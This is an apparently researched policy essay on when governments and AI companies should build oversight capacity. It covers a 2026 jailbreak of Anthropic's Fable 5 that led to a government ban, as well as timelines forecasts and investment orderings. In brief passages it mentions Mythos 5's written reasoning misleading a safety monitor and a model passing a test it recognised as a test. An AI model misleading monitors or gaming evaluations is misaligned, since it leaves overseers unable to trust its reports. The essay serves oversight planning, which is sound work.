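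Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, but by mid-1962 his bill had been weakened in committee. In July a newspaper reported Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide. Congress then passed a much stronger bill, which the president signed in October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did help people sleep. Kefauver had already wanted it for other reasons, and it passed because of the scandal. The main new rule in the 1938 law, by contrast, came from the crisis itself.

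### Capacity bought in a hurry

A crisis can also produce capacity that arrives late and soon disappears. Britain entered the COVID-19 pandemic without a system for large-scale testing and tracing, so in May 2020 the government launched NHS Test and Trace in England. Its budget reached £37 billion over two years.

The money quickly increased the number of tests laboratories could process, from about 100,000 a day in May to more than 500,000 by the end of October. Contact tracing was less successful. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found that at one point in June the call handlers were working for only 1% of their paid hours. The following March, a parliamentary committee said there was still no clear evidence of how effective the whole programme had been. The government merged the programme into a new agency in October 2021 and ended routine contact tracing in England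 in February 2022.

No government would keep an emergency system the size of Test and Trace once the emergency had passed. But Test and Trace had relied heavily on consultants and contractors, who took much of what they had learned with them. The programme supports the view that governments would build capacity after a crisis anyway in one respect, because a rich government can buy machines and laboratory space within months, though organising people who had never worked together was harder.

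### From the task force to the June order

The American response to Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing to such a test for AI. According to IFP, officials had more than a year's warning that models were approaching this level of hacking ability. When Anthropic announced the model in early April 2026, the White House still had to set up a task force in a hurry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. The Treasury soon became one of the main voices on AI, although Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that it had previously had very little to do with AI policy.

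Government agencies' access to Mythos was haphazard. The NSA was using the model and the US centre was reportedly testing it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, did not have it. Mills reported in April that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, though it was unclear whether this had slowed the agency down.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made matters worse. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. When agencies asked whether they could use Mythos, the White House budget office said it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite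 blacklist* (2026). CISA got full access only in June, and even then the White House had not told it how to use the model, according to a US official cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

The US centre's new testing agreements, announced in May, were the most orderly part of the response, probably because the centre could build on those from 2024. White House policy was less settled. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that models should have to be proven safe before release, as new drugs are. AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* recounts that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, backed away from the idea the same evening. On 21 May Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary review of new models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump called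 off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already on their way, after a phone call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. It lets developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, down from 90 in the draft, and rules out mandatory licensing. The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, according to Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). NIST, the centre's parent agency, has only a consulting role. Even that role was added late, since the May draft left the Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST, out of its chain of consultation, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

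### Ninety minutes to fix a model

The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos model with extra safeguards for general use. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that got past some of those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Bessent. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to deal with the jailbreak.

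The Commerce Department then used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

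Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could get similar help from rival models. It had an interest in saying so, but Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity experts later told the administration much the same. If they were right, the government had punished one company for a weakness that its competitors shared.

The US centre's tests had little effect on the decision, although its director, Chris Fall, reportedly knew what the model could do. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. The centre had a larger role afterwards. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem, but the centre and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, and the company had to make more. The models returned on 1 July. This account comes from an unnamed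 US official, who had reason to make the process sound rigorous.

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before release (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). The centre tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. A White House official then insisted to Mills that OpenAI had not needed permission.

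Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration finished designing its voluntary tests in August. A month later, the administration had still not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Experts who were asked second

The government decided with little help from its experts that the fault in Fable was serious enough to justify a ban, and then in June asked them whether Anthropic's repair was good enough. The first decision needed expertise at least as much as the second, because it required judging whether the jailbreak made Fable more dangerous than models already on sale. The centre was well placed to make that comparison, but no rule required anyone to ask it, and the bigger budget that IFP wants would not have changed that.

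The centre's work still had some value. Without technical staff of its own, the government would have had to take Anthropic's word on the repairs or keep the models offline for longer. The NSA might have done this work alone, so it is hard to say how much difference the centre made.

The government had also abandoned some earlier preparation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that in January 2025 Trump revoked a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results. The scheme might not have prevented the confusion, since Anthropic had told officials about Mythos voluntarily. In June, Washington had no agreed way to report a serious jailbreak and no body responsible for judging it. Instead, the warning came through a chance conversation between a chief executive and the White House.

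Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) worry in *The Next Mythos Moments* that after seeing a competitor lose its best model overnight, a developer may hesitate to tell the government about a dangerous ability in its own. A crude government reaction to one crisis can therefore leave officials less informed before the next.

On the rival view, a crisis will make governments build capacity. Mythos led to some new capacity, including the testing agreements, orders to hire more cybersecurity specialists and a plan for the Treasury to coordinate repairs to vulnerable software. But Congress had passed no law to protect or expand the US centre by early December. The bans came much faster. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on 26 May, 17 days before the export controls, that without a settled process the White House would have to improvise under pressure and would probably overreach.

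A defender of the rival view would probably be right that Mythos was only a scare and that a disaster with many victims would produce more than a few agreements. But that is a poor reason to wait, because the government would have to get through the disaster with whatever capacity it had already built.

### How much time a warning gives

Defenders had unusually good conditions with Mythos, because Anthropic kept the first version private and companies responsible for important software used it to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for this. Defences against an AI-assisted biological attack would take much longer, because they include vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment. Some dangers also can't be undone. For example, a government can't recall a model once its developer has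 released it for anyone to download.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closely guarded model and reaches attackers *m* months later, while the defence takes *b* months to build. A government that starts building at that first warning leaves people exposed for *b* − *m* months, or not at all if *b* is less than *m*. If *m* is 6, software repairs that take 2 months are ready in time, but a biological defence that takes 24 months arrives 18 months late. Starting a year before the warning would cut the biological delay to 6 months but would gain nothing for the software repairs.

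The numbers are invented, but they show why the rival view can be right about one danger and wrong about another. Faster AI progress may shorten *m*. It may also shorten *b*, since the models that find software flaws can help repair them, but it does much less to speed up building a vaccine factory or vetting staff. The emergency examiners of 1986 could help within weeks only because other districts had already trained them.

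Early capacity made the clearest difference where experts could act on their own judgement. Kelsey could send back an application without a senator's permission, and the FDA's inspectors could start tracing sulfanilamide at once. It made the least difference where politicians were free to decide before consulting experts, as they were in June 2026. Even then, a government that wants advice during a crisis needs the means to produce it. The UK institute took five months to build its hardest simulated network. If an American team had started a similar one when Anthropic announced Mythos and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in September, about two months after the government lifted its ban.

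## In what order should governments and companies invest?

Governments can't hire experts, pass laws, negotiate with developers and design tests all at once, so they have to decide what to start first. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, sets out the most developed strategy for governments that don't know when very powerful AI will arrive or what it will do.

### Radical optionality

The essay rests on four assumptions:

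1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop "transformative" AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to gain the benefits and limit the risks.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
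4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock call their strategy of preparing now and regulating later "radical" because of how much they want governments to spend. They think almost any sum is justified, since even a measure with only a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would be worth paying for. The main harm they want governments to avoid is lost innovation.

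This calculation leaves out how measures become less effective over time. One that works well in 2027 may be of little use by the time anyone needs it. Governments and companies also can't buy everything on their list, because they and independent testers all recruit from the same small group of specialists.

Many of the proposed measures are ways to gather information. Companies would publish some of it and send more sensitive material to a government office, and auditors would later check whether companies followed their own safety plans. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Starting early would let officials practise handling company secrets before a crisis.

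They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A bill in Congress would protect anyone at an AI company who reports a serious danger to the right agency, even if the company has broken no law. For instance, it would probably have been legal to release a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos without warning.

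Governments would test models themselves and subsidise independent testers. They would hire more experts than current rules require, to keep some in reserve, and could add a "reserve corps" of outside specialists to call on in an emergency. The corps would resemble the 250 examiners lent to Dallas in 1986, except that some members might work for the companies under review. Governments would also write detailed voluntary standards for protecting models from theft, and could make compliance a condition of grants and contracts.

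Finally, Winter and Bullock want agencies rather than legislators to define which models a law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind one of the best systems of the time. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than a legislature, though Winter and Bullock accept that voters have less control over agencies.

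The claim that "institutional lead times are long" is true of legislation but too broad, since the UK institute began testing models within months.

### Objections from both sides

Winter and Bullock answer four objections. The first is that agencies with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of the measures they propose gather information rather than restrict anyone. The second is that flexible agencies may weaken democratic control. They reply that an unprepared government might resort to something less democratic, such as a secret crash programme to build AI itself. The third is that governments could abuse these powers, which is why Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. The fourth is that private bodies could do most of the regulating, but they argue that a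 competent public office would still have to license or supervise those bodies.

The US centre lost a director and its freedom to publish, which weakens the reply about elected politicians. Their supervision can restrain an overeager agency, but it does not protect one they want to silence. A legal duty to publish would protect it better, as would an institute in another country that tests the same models.

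People who prefer to rely on markets and "soft law", such as voluntary standards, can cite nuclear power. Winter and Bullock themselves think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by increasing air pollution. Bullock also describes Gabriel Weil's proposal to make developers pay for the risks they create, through compulsory insurance and strict liability for some harms.

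The essay replies that nobody would leave the ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. This is a good argument that very dangerous AI will need some rules, but it doesn't show how early to prepare them. A stronger reply is that liability also requires expertise, as in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Other critics think preparation is too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, before companies know how to make such systems safe. If they are right, a government that is still recruiting in 2027 will have waited too long to decide on a pause.

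Winter and Bullock answer such critics by arguing that governments predict technology badly and find rules hard to undo. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 American law on home audio copying mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. In April 2026 they also thought sweeping restrictions had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Two months later the US government forced two leading models offline within a day, though it used existing powers and targeted only one company. Enforcing a pause would also require inspectors who could tell whether companies were secretly training models, so a pause would increase the need for oversight capacity.

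An early body may also do harm. If it depends on companies for access or money, it may soften its findings. It may prepare for the wrong danger, as Britain did with influenza. It may give false assurance, which could be worse than no body. Ministers might relax after a model passed a test that it had recognised as a test. These dangers are good reasons to favour general skills over narrow plans and to publish what each test could not detect, but waiting would not remove any of them.

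### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem behind this dispute. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, city planners in 1900 could have limited the role of cars, but they could not foresee the traffic, and by the time it appeared, the roads were already built.

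Winter and Bullock's measures address both sides of the dilemma. Reports and tests reveal harms earlier, while trained staff and adaptable laws make it easier to act late. Collingridge similarly recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong.

The dilemma is less severe for some AI models than for others. Anthropic could take two models offline in an evening because it ran them on computers it controlled. That would have been harder if hospitals and banks had depended on them, and impossible if anyone could have downloaded them. Oversight bodies can become hard to change too. If a law prescribes a particular test, they may have to keep running it long after it stops being useful.

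### What takes longest and what fades fastest

The six parts of oversight capacity differ in how early a government needs to start on them:

| Part | Lead time | Rate of loss | Ease of transfer | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Months for 20 to 30 specialists; two to three years for 100 or more | About 4% a month with two-year tours; far more after a relocation or mass dismissal | High | Low, because staff can change projects |
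| Methods | Weeks to adopt free tools; 5 to 20 months for difficult new tests | Fast for tests, slow for software | Low for tests, high for software | High if a pass gives false assurance |
| Access to models | About nine months for the first US agreements | Slow so far, but developers can refuse | High for a company's later models | Low |
| Money | Usually one budget cycle | Depends on each new budget | High | Low compared with most public programmes |
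| Legal power | More than five years for the EU's rules on general-purpose models | Slow | High for powers to demand information, low for technical rules | Low for powers to demand information, high for technical rules |
| Standing | Unpredictable | Can disappear in days | High | One false alarm may do lasting damage |

Most of the lead times in the table come from one or two organisations, and the last two columns are largely judgement. Still, the table suggests that governments should start early on measures that are slow to build, last well and do little harm if they turn out to be wrong, such as a legal power to demand incident reports. It also suggests waiting longer on measures that governments can build quickly and will soon have to replace, such as tests designed for one generation of models.

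### Nearly seven doublings

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If an oversight body needs 24 months to become competent, the length will double nearly seven times at that rate (24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.7). The best models will then complete tasks about 100 times as long as when the body started.

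The doubling time seems fairly reliable for this kind of task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% change in either direction would give 6.1 to 7.4 doublings, or 67-fold to 170-fold growth. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

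AI may be improving more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tasks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would put real work at OpenAI about 18 months behind the estimates, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. If the length of real tasks doubled only every eight months, the new body would face three doublings, or an eightfold increase.

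Starting earlier makes the body ready sooner, but the models improve just as much while it is being built. Building it faster reduces the problem. If the body becomes competent in 12 months, there are 3.3 doublings in that time, which is a tenfold increase instead of a hundredfold one. Another solution is to begin with things that don't depend on what models can do, such as hiring and legal powers, and leave the tests until last.

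### Can AI tools help overseers catch up?

Better models could also help overseers work faster. Models can already write much of the software for a new test and search the test's records for signs of problems. Deciding what to test is harder. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR called the level of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI may soon be able to help design tests too.

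Suppose an institute's 24-month lead time consists of 6 months for hiring, 6 for negotiating access to models, 8 for building tests and 4 for learning to interpret the results. If AI makes building the tests four times as fast, that stage takes 2 months and the total falls to 18. The institute could save another 6 months without AI by negotiating while it hires. Together, the two changes would halve the lead time to 12 months. The figures are invented, but they show why an institute can't rely on AI alone to shorten its lead time. Even if AI built the tests instantly, the other stages would still take 16 months when done one after another.

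Governments may also be slow to adopt such tools, though Winter and Bullock expect private regulators to adopt them more easily. The tools can also share the faults of the models they check, as Anthropic found when the written reasoning of Mythos 5 misled one of its monitors. An institute should therefore use models from more than one developer and have people check a sample of the results.

### An order for governments

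Lead times and rates of loss suggest the following order for a government that is starting now. Several steps can overlap:

| Step | Why it comes here | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hire 20 to 30 specialists, with competitive pay and fast recruitment | The other steps need their advice | Evidence: the UK institute did this within months, and Dallas showed the cost of losing experts |
| 2. Begin legislation on access, incident reports and whistleblowers | It takes longest and lasts well | Evidence on lead times; judgement that broad powers can come before expertise |
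| 3. Sign agreements with developers and other institutes | They provide access until the law takes effect | Evidence, but mainly from two institutes |
| 4. Secure funding for several years and a legal duty to publish | Political support may not last | Evidence that required work survives cuts; judgement that this would hold for AI |
| 5. Decide when ministers must consult the experts, and rehearse it | Good advice is useless if it arrives after the decision | Judgement, based mainly on the bans of June 2026 |
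| 6. Build difficult tests and replace them regularly | Tests age fastest | Evidence from the UK institute |
| 7. Write detailed technical standards | Mistakes are costly and hard to undo | Judgement |

The most disputed choice is leaving technical standards until last. The EU adopted its rules before it had built much of its expertise, and *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the risk that it will lack the skill to enforce them. But if a danger is already well understood, a government should not postpone a standard just to follow the table's order.

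As a compromise, Winter and Bullock propose "if-then" rules, which legislators pass now but which take effect only when a specified event occurs. A rule might require stronger security once a model can break into well-defended networks. Passing the rule in advance would avoid a delay of several years after the danger appears. But someone still has to judge whether the event has occurred, and Anthropic's dispute over its own research threshold shows how difficult that can be. If-then rules therefore also depend on experts who can measure what models do.

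A small country that uses other institutes' tests would still need a few people of its own who understand the results well enough to advise ministers.

### An order for companies

AI companies already have specialists, money and full access to their own models. They are more likely to lack independent checks and a willingness to delay a profitable release. Their order should begin with protections that managers can't easily neglect when a launch is approaching:

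| Step | Why it comes here | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate dangerous tests, monitor them as they run and keep full records | Failures are already happening | Evidence from the incidents of 2026 |
| 2. Protect models from theft | A company can't recall a stolen model | Judgement |
| 3. Give safety staff the authority to delay a release | Warnings have little effect without it | Evidence from NASA and banking; judgement for AI |
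| 4. Start regular staff surveys and record how many safety staff leave | Nobody can collect the early figures later | Evidence from hospitals and the chemical industry |
| 5. Give outside reviewers access and the right to publish | Companies can miss or play down their own failures | Evidence, but mainly from METR's work with Anthropic |
| 6. Attach firm consequences to the thresholds in the safety framework | Companies need good measurements first | Judgement |

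Companies could reasonably move the last step, setting a firm threshold, earlier because it might push them to build the other protections, as Anthropic says its policy has done. But companies' frameworks have become better at measuring danger while their promises to hold back have weakened. A company will find it harder to abandon a threshold unnoticed if it already monitors its tests and lets outsiders publish.

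### If powerful systems arrive in 2027, or in 2035

Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

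Their main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI progress is about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The news could be important or their model could be poor, and they are still investigating why it was wrong. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

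Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%. Erdil doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own development with a fixed supply of chips, and gives 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

In Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, gave a median date of 2047 for AI surpassing highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical job. They answered in the spring, before METR's assessment. The same group expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, so even people who think full automation is decades away expect some powerful abilities soon.

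A government preparing for 2027 has about a year, which is too short to write a major law or found a large institute, so it will have to rely mostly on existing laws. It should expand existing teams, borrow trained staff, renew agreements with developers and decide who will advise ministers in an emergency. Companies preparing for 2027 should put most of their effort into isolating tests and protecting models. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the model itself.

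The year 2035 falls between the two sets of forecasts. A government preparing for it has time to pass a law, find the flaws and amend it, and to fund university training for specialists who will start work in the 2030s. But it should not spend heavily on tests now, because the experience gained from them fades. If 96% of that experience were retained each month, only 2% would be left after eight years, or about 38% if the monthly rate were 99%.

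Since nobody knows which date is right, a government can compare the harm from hurrying unnecessarily (*C*) with the harm that hurrying would prevent if arrival is early (*L*). If *p* is the chance of early arrival, hurrying is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. This means *L* has to be more than nine times *C* at Erdil's lower figure of 10%, but only larger than *C* at 50%.

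The downside of a year of faster hiring and better security is small compared with the harm from a serious failure of oversight, so these steps probably pass this test even at 10%. A pause has a much larger downside because it would also delay the benefits of AI. Someone can therefore support urgent preparation and still think, as Erdil does, that it is too early to pause. The best plan is probably to prepare for 2027 during the coming year and begin work on the law at the same time, since the law will take years whichever forecast is right.

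### Paying for upkeep

Governments also have to decide how long to keep paying. In the forgetting model, an institute that puts in one unit of effort a month and keeps 96% of its experience each month has 19.2 units of experience after three years. It needs 0.77 units of effort a month to stay at that level, so its government can cut spending by no more than 23% without reducing the institute's experience. If the institute keeps 99% each month, the government can cut about 70%. If its tests become outdated and raise the total loss to 10% a month, the government can cut almost nothing.

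One-off grants suit things that last, such as software and secure buildings. They are a poor way to pay for staff. An institute with 100 specialists who stay for two years on average has to hire about 50 people a year to remain the same size.

Suppose a minister can afford either 100 specialists for three years or 50 for six. At a retention rate of 0.96, the larger team has twice as much experience at the end of the third year. If the government then closes the larger team, 4.4 units of its experience remain at the end of the sixth year, while the smaller team has 11.8 and is still working.
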